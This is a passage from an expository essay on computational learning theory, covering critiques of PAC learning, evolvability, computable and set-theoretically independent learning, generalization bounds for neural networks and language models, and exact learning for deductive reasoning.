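Michael Pazzani and Wendy Sarrett proposed calculating a learner's average error instead. Hirschberg and Pazzani (1991), in *Average Case Analysis of a k-CNF Learning Algorithm*, applied the idea to Valiant's striking-out method. In one of their cases, the target is "A and B", and a third feature, C, is irrelevant. The learner keeps C as a condition until it sees a positive example without it. If C is present in a proportion p of positive cases, the condition survives n positive examples with probability pⁿ, and the rule then wrongly rejects a proportion 1 − p of positive cases. The expected error on positive cases is therefore

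pⁿ(1 − p).

Ten positive examples reduce the error to 0.05% if p is ½, but only to 3.5% if p is 10/11. The error falls exponentially for any fixed p, but for every n there is some p for which it is about 0.37/n. An error bound that holds for all values of p can therefore shrink no faster than 1/n, which accounts for part of the gap between PAC bounds and experience. In Hirschberg and Pazzani's simulations, the observed error agreed with their predictions and always stayed below the PAC bound.

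To make such a prediction, they must know the target and how often each feature occurs, and they assume that the features are independent. They acknowledge that this is the information needed to generate artificial data. Anyone who has it could therefore run the learner and measure its error directly. They also grant that the PAC model is meant to guarantee performance rather than predict it.

Distribution-specific learning is a compromise that fixes the distribution but not the target. Theorists often assume that all combinations of features are equally likely, which can make learning much easier. Suppose there are 20 features and being a lion requires ten of them. Only one case in 1,024 is a lion, so the rule "nothing is a lion" has an error below 0.1% even though it misses every lion. More realistic distributions are harder to analyse, and a result for one distribution may not hold for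 a slightly different one.

Requiring a learner to succeed in every case also makes it easier to prove that learning is hard. The seating puzzle becomes a hard learning problem only under a distribution built from the puzzle. This objection applies less to the cryptographic results, because Eve can make her examples from random messages, and a good cipher must resist attack for almost every key, not just the one that is hardest to break.

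Another early complaint was that real data contain mistakes and that many concepts have no exact definition. A single zebra labeled "lion" can make the striking-out method permanently remove a condition that belongs to the target. Agnostic learning tolerates such errors because it assumes nothing about how the labels arise, but it needs far more examples, and for conjunctions the search becomes NP-hard. The negative results still hold, since a class that is infeasible to learn from perfect data is no easier to learn when the data may contain mistakes.

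### A brain has a fixed size

Complexity theory classifies an algorithm by how its running time grows as problems get larger without limit. But a brain or a computer has a fixed size and handles problems of limited size. For these problems, whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time is an unreliable guide to whether it is feasible.

Finding the conjunction with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, but with 20 features, a computer that makes a billion checks per second can try all 3.5 billion conjunctions on the 21,817 examples the agnostic bound requires in 21 hours. Learning k-CNF formulas takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but with k = 10 and 100 features, there are about 19 quadrillion possible clauses. The same computer would need about seven months to check them all against a single example.

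The best reply is that growth matters even to a learner of fixed size, because the learner can't control how many features are relevant. With 40 features instead of 20, trying every conjunction takes 15 million years instead of 21 hours. Unless P = NP, no method can keep the growth polynomial for every sample. When the size is fixed, one can estimate the number of steps directly, as cryptographers do when they choose a 128-bit key. Such estimates suit brains better than growth rates do, but they depend on the details of the machine and on guesses about the best possible method.

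In his review for SIAM News, Davis illustrates how coarse the standard distinction is. He thinks this kind of analysis presumably couldn't tell a theory in which evolution takes 40 million years from one in which it takes 4 billion, but it might rule out one in which it takes 10^20,000 years.

### Learning without labels

Davis mainly objects that Valiant's 2013 book presents PAC learning as a universal framework. In his view, the model applies naturally only to learning categories from labelled examples, and only if the categories can be defined exactly or to any desired accuracy. Much learning doesn't fit this description. Someone who sorts unfamiliar animals into groups, for example, has no labels to learn from. Valiant denies that such unsupervised learning is a useful concept for studying natural learning, but Davis points out that he relies on an example of it when he remarks in passing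 that people may have figured out that each animal belongs to one species. Davis suspects that people learned this. Since nobody perceives species directly, they would have had to notice that animals fall into classes whose members resemble one another and breed only among themselves.

The restriction to yes/no answers is easy to lift. If we replace the count of mistakes with a loss that penalizes mistaking a lion for a zebra more than the reverse, similar mathematics covers problems with several labels or numerical predictions. Missing labels are a more serious difficulty, because then nothing in the data shows that a grouping is wrong.

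Davis also warns that small changes in how a problem is formulated can determine whether it is learnable. For example, Pitt and Valiant's two-term formulas are infeasible to learn in one form and easy to learn in another. An analysis of an inaccurate model may therefore be useless.

Some changes to the formulation make less difference. In one alternative model, an opponent chooses the examples one at a time instead of drawing them at random, and the learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible. For conjunctions over 20 features, the striking-out method makes at most 21 mistakes, however long the sequence, because the first mistake removes 20 of the 40 literals and each later one removes at least one more. If an efficient learner can keep its mistakes below a polynomial limit in this model, the class is also efficiently PAC learnable. Sensitivity to the formulation is a problem mainly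 when nobody knows which formulation is accurate, and Davis thinks evolution is such a case.

### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

In *Evolvability* (2009), Valiant asks which biological mechanisms could evolve in realistic populations within realistic periods. He answers by treating evolution as, in Feldman and Valiant's words, "nothing other than a constrained form of computational learning".

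A species of bird, for example, has to choose which berries to eat, and its genes encode its current policy for choosing. The target is the ideal policy, which gives the best answer for every kind of berry. A policy's performance is the proportion of cases in which it agrees with the target minus the proportion in which it disagrees, so a policy that is right 80% of the time scores 0.6. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and experience gives a rough measure of how well each performs. If any variant is better than the current policy, a better one replaces it; otherwise, a variant that performs about equally well does. A class of targets is evolvable if some process of this kind very probably comes close to a perfect score within a polynomial number of generations, whichever target in the class is the ideal policy.

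*Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) points out that a learner with labelled examples can simulate any evolutionary process in Valiant's model, so whatever is evolvable is also learnable. Not everything learnable is evolvable, because evolution responds only to overall performance. A bird that eats a poisonous berry can't rewrite its genes to exclude that berry. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), a class is evolvable exactly when a learner could learn it by asking only how strongly various rules correlate with the target.

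Suppose a berry is safe if an odd number of certain features are present, and all combinations of features are equally common. A learner with labelled berries can identify the relevant features by solving a system of equations. But any policy that counts a different set of features is right exactly half the time and scores 0, so natural selection cannot favour sets that are closer to the correct one. With 100 features, there are about 10^30 possible sets.

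In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) found new evolution algorithms and took them as evidence that evolvability is more versatile than earlier results had suggested. He later proved that even single conjunctions are not evolvable if the process has to work for every distribution. Valiant had shown that conjunctions without negations are evolvable when all cases are equally likely, so here too the result depends on how the problem is formulated.

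Davis doubts that any of this is a useful model of evolution. He asks how far it is reasonable to see adaptation as the execution of an algorithm, especially in the chemistry from which life emerged. He also asks why a species should have to cope with every problem in some collection, and how anyone could find out which problems the environment might present. Valiant's reply to people who say that his theory of evolution isn't theirs is that they should specify their own mechanism as precisely as he did and explain why it works as fast as it has, according to Asian Scientist's *Biological Evolution & Machine Learning Are Similar, Says Turing Award Winner Leslie Valiant*.

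It is fair to demand a precise model, but a precise model can still be inaccurate. The negative result about conjunctions doesn't show that any particular trait could not have evolved, because birds meet only the berries that grow where they live. To draw conclusions about actual species, biologists would need to know which targets and distributions occur in nature, and Davis is right that Valiant's theory doesn't supply this information.

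### Learning that no program can do

Some theorists think that before asking whether learning is fast, we should ask whether a program can do it at all. Valiant's definition requires a fast algorithm, but the purely statistical definition allows a learner to be any function from samples to rules, including one that no program can compute. Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *On Learnability with Computable Learners*, introduced the intermediate requirement that some program can do the learning, however long it takes. They showed that a finite VC dimension is then no longer enough to guarantee learnability.

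*On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) describes an example that uses the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. In the example, every program has a number i and a corresponding rule i. Rule i answers yes to 2i, and also to 2i + 1 if program i stops when it receives its own number as input. It answers no to everything else.

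This class has a VC dimension of 1, but no program can learn it. Suppose the only case that ever occurs is 2i, with the label yes. Only rule i fits, so the learner has to output that rule. Applying the rule to 2i + 1 would then show whether program i stops, which no program can determine for every i.

As with the seating puzzle, the difficulty disappears if the learner may answer in a different form. Each rule labels at most two numbers "yes", so the learner can just memorise the numbers it has seen labelled "yes".

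Sterkenburg proves that no program can learn another class, whatever form the program's answer takes. The class has a rule for each number s, and rule s answers yes to x if program x, given its own number, stops within s steps. If a program could learn this class, one could also compute, for any large enough group of programs, a pattern of yes and no answers that no rule in the class gives. But someone could then write a group of programs that compute the pattern excluded for their own group, with each program stopping if its answer in the pattern is yes and running forever if it is no. For a large enough s, rule s would give that pattern, which is a contradiction.

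These classes are artificial because they depend on an arbitrary numbering of programs. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024), in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, prove that a program can learn any natural class that is PAC learnable, under mild assumptions such as that a program can list the rules in the class. Roughly, a class is natural in their sense if the facts about it stay the same when all programs gain access to the same extra information. There are exceptions without those assumptions, but people are unlikely to want to learn them. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025), in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, extend the theory of computable learning to any finite number of labels.

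The objection therefore applies to the statistical definition but not to Valiant's, which requires a fast algorithm and therefore a program. For the classes that people normally use, the obstacle is computing time.

### A learning problem that depends on set theory

Agarwal and colleagues had a further reason to require a program. In 2019 Shai Ben-David and four colleagues described a learning problem whose solvability nobody can prove or refute from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, explains their motivating example, which is choosing the advertisement most likely to interest a website's next visitor.

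In the abstract version, each visitor is a number and there are no labels. Visits follow an unknown distribution over finitely many visitors, and the number of visitors is also unknown. After a fixed number of visits, the learner must choose a finite set of visitors that will probably account for at least two-thirds of future visits.

If the visitors are whole numbers, three visits are enough. The learner names every number from 0 up to the largest it has seen. This fails only if all three visits come from low numbers that together account for less than two-thirds of the traffic, and the chance of that is below (2/3)³, or about 30%.

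If a visitor can be any real number between 0 and 1, this method fails because infinitely many numbers lie below the largest one. The learner needs another way to order the numbers. According to the continuum hypothesis, no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than that of real numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the numbers can be ordered so that those before any given one can be listed as first, second, third and so on, and a two-stage version of the method works. In general, the problem is solvable if and only if there are finitely many sizes of infinity between the whole numbers and the real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown that ZFC doesn't settle the continuum hypothesis, and it doesn't settle this weaker condition either.

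Ben-David and colleagues concluded that nothing like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in general. This gives some support to Davis's view that a theory of labelled examples is not a universal theory of learning. The result doesn't affect what we know about lions or conjunctions, because the theorem linking PAC learning to the VC dimension still holds.

The practical significance is doubtful. Reyzin writes in *Unprovability comes to machine learning* that nobody yet knows whether this way of posing learning problems will be useful. Hart proves that any solution for real numbers would have to be a badly behaved function (one that is not Borel measurable), and he prefers to call the problem impossible rather than undecidable. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (2019) infers that no algorithm could solve it. The difficulty also disappears if the potential visitors can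 be numbered, which is true of anything a computer can store.

Requiring a program does not remove undecidability. Sterkenburg describes a class, due to Matthias Caro, that has a finite VC dimension if and only if ZFC is consistent. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so ZFC can't settle whether the class is learnable. Sterkenburg adds that most scholars would still say the question has a definite answer, because it is ultimately about whole numbers. Whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite answer is much more controversial.

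### Where the features come from

All these theories start after someone has decided how to describe the cases and which rules to consider, so one could object that they leave out the hardest part of learning. Buntine notes that an expert typically supplies the language in which a learner states its rules. In the early survey *Machine Learning*, Dietterich calls such assumptions the learner's bias and explains that learning from examples is impossible without them.

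A learner can't avoid the problem by adding every feature that might be useful. Suppose the plant should anneal steel exactly when two of its features differ. No conjunction of the original features expresses this, but a single new feature that records whether the two differ does. With 20 original features, adding one for each of the 190 pairs raises the bound for conjunctions from 532 examples to 4,707. Adding one for every set of features, to record whether an odd number of them are present, raises it to about 23 million, which is 22 times the number of possible cases.

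Valiant's answer, which goes back to his 1984 paper, is that a teacher builds up hard concepts from simpler ones in a suitable order. In the berry example, if all 100 features count, the teacher first gives examples of berries in which features 1 and 2 differ, and names that concept. The teacher then does the same for berries in which the new concept differs from feature 3, and so on. After 99 lessons, each comparing two things the pupil can already recognise, the pupil can tell which berries are safe. Errors add up as they do in robust logic, so if each lesson leaves an error of 0.1%, the final concept is right at least 90% of the time.

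Teaching in steps explains how a pupil can acquire a difficult concept, but only if the teacher already has the concept and knows which steps lead to it. It doesn't explain how anyone found those steps. The objection is therefore a good one against PAC learning as a complete theory of human learning, but not against its results about learners whose features are already fixed. Neural networks develop intermediate features during training without a teacher to name them, so their success is evidence about how much a teacher has to supply.

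## Whether the theory explains what neural networks learn

A neural network is a rule with a very large number of adjustable weights. Its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes on a simple function of it. The units in the middle layers act as the intermediate features. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts them in the direction that most reduces the errors on a batch of examples, a method called gradient descent. PAC theory predicts how many examples and how much computing such a learner needs, and the two kinds of prediction have fared differently.

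### Networks that fit random labels

A bound based on the size of the class, such as the VC-dimension bound, gives a useful guarantee only if the class is small enough for the number of examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether successful networks meet that condition. They used CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They trained several networks on the correct labels, then trained the same networks on a copy in which every label was replaced with a random one. In the copy, one truck might be labeled "cat" and the next "ship", so no rule connected the photographs to their labels.

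| Network | Weights | New photographs, correct labels | Training photographs, random labels | New photographs, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% right | 100% right | 9.8% right |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three plain middle layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One plain middle layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

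The networks memorised practically every random label, and training time rose only by a small factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network got 95.2% of the random training labels right. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still memorised them all, but their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

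The experiment limits how tight a bound based only on the class and the number of examples can be. Such a bound holds for every distribution, including the one with random labels, on which the small Inception network made no mistakes in training but misclassified about 90% of new photographs. Unless that run was a rare exception, a valid bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test error. It must allow the same gap when the labels are correct, although the actual gap was only 14 points. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n cases with d features. For 50,000 of these photographs, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table have.

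The figures in the table come from networks trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. With the safeguards, small Inception got 89.1% of new photographs right instead of 85.8%. On ImageNet they made a bigger difference, raising accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%, but even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% that guessing would score. The safeguards help, but they can't be the main reason that networks generalise.

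Perhaps we should count only the rules that gradient descent reaches, which are a small part of the class when the labels make sense. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed problems in which even this fails. They counted only the rules that gradient descent produces for one particular distribution, all of which have a test error below some small ε, but the bound still allowed an error of more than 1 − ε.

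Their result concerns uniform convergence, the requirement that *every* rule in the set has about the same error on a typical sample as on future cases. A rule can be right about nearly all cases and still be wrong about most of a particular sample. If the set contains such a rule for every sample, the requirement is never met, even though training always produces a good rule.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that a class is learnable for every distribution only if its VC dimension is finite. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a condition necessary for learnability in general may not explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with an explicit safeguard such as the penalty on large weights.

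### Bounds that depend on the rule

Other bounds depend on the rule that training found instead of on the whole class. In the bound for finite classes, the learner in effect divides the permitted risk δ equally among the rules. It may divide δ unequally, as long as it fixes the shares before seeing the data. If each rule h gets a share P(h), and the shares add up to no more than 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

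error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

P is called a prior, although the bound holds whether or not P reflects anyone's beliefs. A common choice of P gives a share of 2^(−L) to a rule that takes L bits to write in some code. The class can then be as large as you like, and a network gets a good guarantee if it fits the data and compresses to a short file. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a learner that picks its rule at random from a distribution.

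With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 10 percentage points only if the file is no longer than about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. The 1.6 million weights of small Inception, at 32 bits each, take up 53 million bits. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained short files in 2022 by confining training to a small subspace of the possible weight settings and then rounding the numbers. For a network with millions of weights, they could guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10 with 95% confidence.

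This kind of bound handles random labels correctly. A list of 50,000 random choices among ten categories contains about 166,000 bits, so a rule that reproduces it will almost certainly need a file of about that length. The bound on the error then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, which is the right result because random labels contain no pattern to learn.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He traces the simplest bounds of this type back to Valiant's 1984 paper. He also reproduces the supposedly mysterious behaviour in much simpler learners. One fits a polynomial of degree 150 to points, with a larger penalty on higher powers. It can fit pure noise perfectly, but when the data follow a simple curve, it uses mostly the low powers and predicts well.

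On this view, a huge class does no harm if the learner prefers simple rules. Wilson attributes this preference in neural networks largely to their size. As a network grows, the weight settings that fit the data and generalise well come to vastly outnumber those that fit it but generalise badly. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted its sample. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent.

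Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reply that calling this preference "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle. The older theorems connect good generalisation with the size of a class, but Sterkenburg et al. know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual rule. Compression bounds are valid, but they are tight only if the rules that fit the data are short in the chosen code, which depends on the problem.

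An example from Zhang and colleagues supports their caution. A rule's norm, the overall size of its weights, is one measure of its simplicity. A method that picks the smallest-norm rule that fits the data misclassified 1.2% of handwritten digits. With better preprocessing it misclassified 0.6%, but the norm rose from 220 to 390.

Wilson is right that the established bounds apply to networks, but they provide less than the original definition did, because a learner can't use them to work out in advance how many examples to collect. A compression bound can be calculated only after training, once the length of the file is known, and by then a test on a thousand fresh cases would usually give a better estimate. The bound is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. It explains why a network that compresses well can be trusted, but not why networks trained on photographs of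 cats and trucks compress so well.

### Bounds for language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Its loss on each token is ln(1/p) nats, where p is the probability it gave that token. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a probability of about 14%. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats, so an upper bound of 11 or more doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

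Lotfi and colleagues published the first useful bounds for large language models in 2024. They counted whole documents as examples because the tokens in a text are not independent of one another. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), this required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely hurt their performance. Lotfi and colleagues then found a way to count tokens instead. Their new bound puts an upper limit on the average loss if each token in the training text were drawn again, with everything before it left unchanged.

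Finzi and colleagues tightened this bound for models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. In their example of a typical model, with each weight rounded to 3 bits, the loss on fresh tokens is guaranteed to exceed the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats. If the training loss is 2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 14% for the correct token, the loss on fresh tokens is at most about 3.8 nats, which corresponds to about 2%. That is much worse than 14% but still about a thousand times better than guessing. For Pythia, a family of openly available models, the bound improved as the models grew.

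The tightest bounds so far come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), which encodes a model as a file that records how to repeat its training instead of listing its weights. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, a "teacher" model trained on real data picks one, and the file records only that choice. This takes few bits as long as the two models' predictions are similar. Anyone with the file can repeat the student's training exactly.

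They tested the method on models that predict English text one character at a time from a set of 96 characters, where random guessing gives a loss of 4.56 nats. With 2 billion characters of training data, the bound fell from 1.51 nats for a model with 1.7 million weights to 1.38 for one with 247 million. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the guaranteed limit on the gap between training and test loss fell to 0.26 nats at the largest size. These bounds improve as networks grow, as the networks' performance does, while bounds based on the size of the class get worse. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models that learn by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check.

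These guarantees are limited. Qiu and colleagues' bound applies to the student, which only approximates the teacher. All the token-level bounds concern new continuations of passages in the training data, so they don't cover new documents or whether what the model writes is true. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that statistical guarantees hold only on average and only for distributions close to that of the training data.

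### Why training works at all

The theory predicts difficulties with computing time that people who train networks seldom meet. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with three units, two in a middle layer and one that combines their outputs. Each unit gives a positive output if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given sample is NP-complete.

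The proof uses the puzzle of the host who must divide guests between two tables so that certain groups don't sit entirely at one. In the simplest version, the network answers yes only if both middle units do. Each guest has a feature, and the sample contains three kinds of case:

- no features present, labelled yes;
- one guest's feature alone, labelled no;
- exactly the features of one group that the host must split up, labelled yes.

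If some weights fit, each guest's own case is rejected by at least one middle unit, and the host seats the guest at the table of one such unit. If a whole group ended up at one table, that table's unit would reject each member's case alone, so each member's weight would be below the unit's threshold. The unit also accepts the case with no features, so its threshold is zero or less, and the sum of the members' weights would therefore be below the threshold as well. The unit would then wrongly reject the group's case, and the weights would not fit. So weights that fit always yield a seating plan, and conversely any seating plan yields weights that fit.

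Yet people routinely train networks with billions of weights. One reason is that photographs and texts don't encode hard computational puzzles. Another is that large networks are easier to fit than small ones. In the two-layer network of Zhang and colleagues, we can calculate the weights directly. We put the cases in some order and give each one a unit that responds only to it and to later cases. We then go through the cases in order, setting each unit's outgoing weight so that its own case comes out right. As with the switch from two-term formulas to 2-CNF, a larger class makes a fitting rule easier to find.

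The drawback is that a good fit is no longer much evidence of a good rule. Gradient descent also fits random labels, so, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes, we may learn nothing about generalisation from a proof that training will succeed.

The hardness results that hold whatever form the answer takes also apply to larger networks, where the difficulty is predicting new cases rather than fitting the sample. A larger network can memorise all of Eve's examples, but if the cipher is good, it will decode the next message no better than chance.

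### Learning parities

Parities are a sharper test, because theory sets a definite limit on how fast gradient descent can learn them. A parity is a rule like the one about safe berries, in which the label depends on whether an odd number of k particular features, out of n, are present. All combinations of features are again equally common. With 50 features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, going from k = 3 to k = 10 raises the bound for finite classes only from 290 examples to 554, but it raises the number of possible sets of k features from 19,600 to about 10 billion.

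Gradient descent has much the same difficulty as natural selection did with the berries. It adjusts the weights using averages over many examples, and these averages contain very little information about which features to try next, because all wrong sets of features do equally badly. Valiant counts deep learning among the "statistical query" algorithms, which learn only from such averages and need time that grows exponentially with k to learn parities.

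In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues trained a variety of standard networks on parities. The networks learned them when k was small, and the number of training steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, close to the theoretical limit. Typically the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the weights on the relevant features were already growing slightly faster than the others long before the error fell, so the networks were not searching at random.

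Here the theory is right about both the successes and the failures of training. The experiments also help show how much a teacher has to supply. A network can find three relevant features by itself, but if fifty of a hundred are relevant, it would need something like Valiant's teacher, who introduces the features one at a time.

### What makes language learnable

No comparable analysis exists for language, but Valiant suggests in his 2026 paper that learning may be easier because related words usually stand close together. A learned rule might have to link four items in a text, as the rule about revenge does. In a 1,000-word passage, there are a trillion ways to position those items. If related words are never more than 20 words apart, the number is closer to 20⁴, or 160,000, which would make such rules far easier to learn than in the worst case.

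This is only a suggestion about one kind of rule. Valiant concedes that there is "no characterization of what makes natural language texts as learnable" as they have turned out to be, even if a model only has to write well-formed sentences and paragraphs. By contrast, he believes some of the simple artificial languages that finite automata recognise are not learnable, even if all strings are equally common. PAC learning deliberately assumes nothing about the distribution, so an explanation of why English is easier will have to come partly from studying what people write.

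## Whether systems trained on examples can reason deductively

A language model can write fluently and still draw false conclusions. György and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this is predictable from how people train such models. A deductive argument fails if any step is wrong, but statistical learning guarantees only good average performance on cases like those in the training data. They concluded that AI systems will reason reliably only if researchers aim for exact learning, which means learning a rule that is correct on every possible input. This standard comes from a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin.

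### The cost of being right every time

György and colleagues judge a rule by its worst case. If ℓ(h, x) is the expected loss of rule h on input x, the learner has to minimise

L*(h) = the largest value of ℓ(h, x) over all inputs x.

For yes/no questions with a loss of 1 for each mistake, L* is 0 if the rule is never wrong and 1 if it is wrong about at least one input.

A PAC learner is tested on the same distribution that its training examples came from. An exact learner may train on one distribution but must also do well on every other, including one that consists entirely of a single difficult case.

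György and colleagues show how much harder this is with linear rules, which output yes if a weighted sum of the features reaches some threshold. Suppose each case is a pair of 50-digit binary numbers, which makes 100 yes/no features. One linear rule outputs yes if the left number is at least as large as the right one, and another outputs yes only if it is larger. The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one in 10^15 random pairs.

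A PAC learner can ignore the difference between the two rules, because its error is practically zero whichever one it learns. The general formula that gave 5,135 examples for "medium build" gives about 130,000 for linear rules over 100 features. An exact learner has to identify the target rule, and it can distinguish the two only by seeing a tie. If two rules disagree with probability p, a sample of fewer than 1/(2p) random cases has less than an even chance of including a case on which they differ. Without such a case, the learner can only guess, so it fails with a probability of at least 1/4 for at least one of the two rules. Here 1/(2p) is 2^49, or about 563 trillion examples.

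Suppose the target labels every input "no", except possibly one known input. With 100 features and uniformly random examples, the learner needs on the order of 2^100 examples to determine that input's label.

György and colleagues extend the bound to particular learners to address the objection that a single system that learns to reason would be enough, even if it could not find every rule in a class. A plain neural network trained by gradient descent starts out treating both labels alike and all features alike. Exchanging the two numbers and flipping every label turns "at least as large" into "larger", so the network cannot distinguish the two rules until it sees an example with two equal numbers. The same bound therefore applies to it. A similar result holds for transformers, the networks used in language models.

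A teacher who knows the target rule can teach it with far fewer examples than random sampling needs. For any linear rule over d yes/no features, at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are enough for a learner that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. For the two 50-digit numbers, d is 100, so 202 examples are enough. But which examples work depends on the learner as well as the rule, and György and colleagues expect that a neural network would do very poorly with the same 202.

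These bounds are sound, but they apply to learners that get only labelled cases. A language model's training text also contains rules, such as "every number is at least as large as itself", and one such rule can settle a question that trillions of random pairs could not. The model must then apply the rule every time, and nothing in its training guarantees that it will.

### Old failures and standing objections

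György and colleagues support their argument with mistakes that models made on easy problems, reported in papers published between 2023 and 2025. The models failed at counting, at simple word problems about family relations and at shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. In one test GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 0.6% of a set of travel-planning problems. György and colleagues grant that newer models often fix the reported failures, but observe that people had always then found new ones of the same kind.

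The list is now a poor guide to what models can do. In October 2026, seven mathematicians who work on computer-checked proofs wrote that AI had "become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*). The theoretical argument still holds despite this progress because it concerns guarantees. A model could pass every existing test and still be wrong about a case that nobody has tried.

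The remaining mistakes may not matter if they are rare enough. György and colleagues consider the objection that training on ever more benchmarks might gradually produce systems that are logical for all practical purposes. They answer that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic, and that people are giving AI systems more and more power to act. This answer is convincing for a system that runs a power station, but less so for one that plans a week's shopping, one of their own examples of everyday deduction.

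It is also hard to tell whether a learner has reached the standard. Confirming by testing that a network always compares two 50-digit binary numbers correctly would require trying about 10^30 pairs. György and colleagues hope for methods that prove a network correct without trying every input, and they think exactness is a useful aim even where nobody can confirm it.

### Learning the steps instead of the answers

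A model may learn a deduction more easily if it is shown the intermediate steps. György and colleagues tested this on small logic puzzles. In one puzzle, anyone who is wrong and frail is impartial, anyone who is frail is grumpy, and a certain person is frail. The task is to determine whether that person is grumpy. In 2023 other researchers had trained a network to give the answer directly. It was nearly perfect on puzzles from the generator that produced its training data, but not on puzzles from a second generator.

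György and colleagues trained a small transformer to write out its reasoning, adding one new fact at a time until it could answer. Its accuracy was 1.0, to the precision they report, on puzzles from the generator it had trained on and 0.999 on puzzles from a second generator. They stress that this is still not exact learning, because the model gets about one in a thousand of the second generator's puzzles wrong.

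Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Nirmit Joshi and colleagues analysed it in PAC terms in 2025, treating the model as one fixed rule, applied repeatedly, for choosing the next token. The question and the rule together determine the whole chain, so if the rule comes from a finite class H, there are at most |H| ways of turning questions into chains. The bound for finite classes therefore applies to whole chains just as it did to single labels. With a million possible rules, 369 worked examples give a 99% chance that at most 5% of future chains contain any mistake, whether the chains have 5 steps or 500. In robust logic the errors of different rules add up, but here one rule takes every step, and the learner has checked it against complete chains.

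Including intermediate steps in the training examples also saves computing time. Gradient descent can't feasibly learn long parities from final answers alone. If each example also records "odd" or "even" after every relevant feature, the learner only has to work out how one feature changes the running result.

Short steps can even make exact learning feasible. Adding two numbers on paper requires the right answer for each of only 200 possible columns: ten digits above, ten below, and either a carry or none. A hundred random sums of 20-digit numbers will very probably include all 200, although there are about 10^40 such sums. A learner that memorised the 200 cases and moved one column to the left each time would add numbers of any length correctly. Yet in the 2024 experiments that György and colleagues cite, transformers trained on arithmetic never generalised perfectly to longer numbers,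 even when researchers adapted the task to help them. So a learner can see every case it needs and still fail to apply the cases in the right place.

### Valiant's recoding of text

In May 2026 Valiant proposed keeping statistical learning but changing the training data. He accepts that the principles of machine learning justify trusting a language model to produce smooth prose, but sees no comparable basis for trusting that the prose is true. He would state in the training text who is related to whom and how, so that the model can learn rules of robust logic, his system for chaining learned rules with bounded error.

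Before training, a separate program analyses a sentence such as "Bob insulted Joe, so Sue, who likes Joe, took revenge on Bob" and places extra tokens beside each name. Each relation between two people becomes two tokens, one marked 1 for the person who does something and one marked 2 for the person it is done to.

| Word | Added tokens |
|---|---|
| Bob | Insulted-1, Revenges-2 |
| Joe | Insulted-2, Likes-2 |
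| Sue | Likes-1, Revenges-1 |

If the text later refers to Joe as "he", the program has to recognise that "he" is Joe and put Insulted-2 and Likes-2 together in at least one place.

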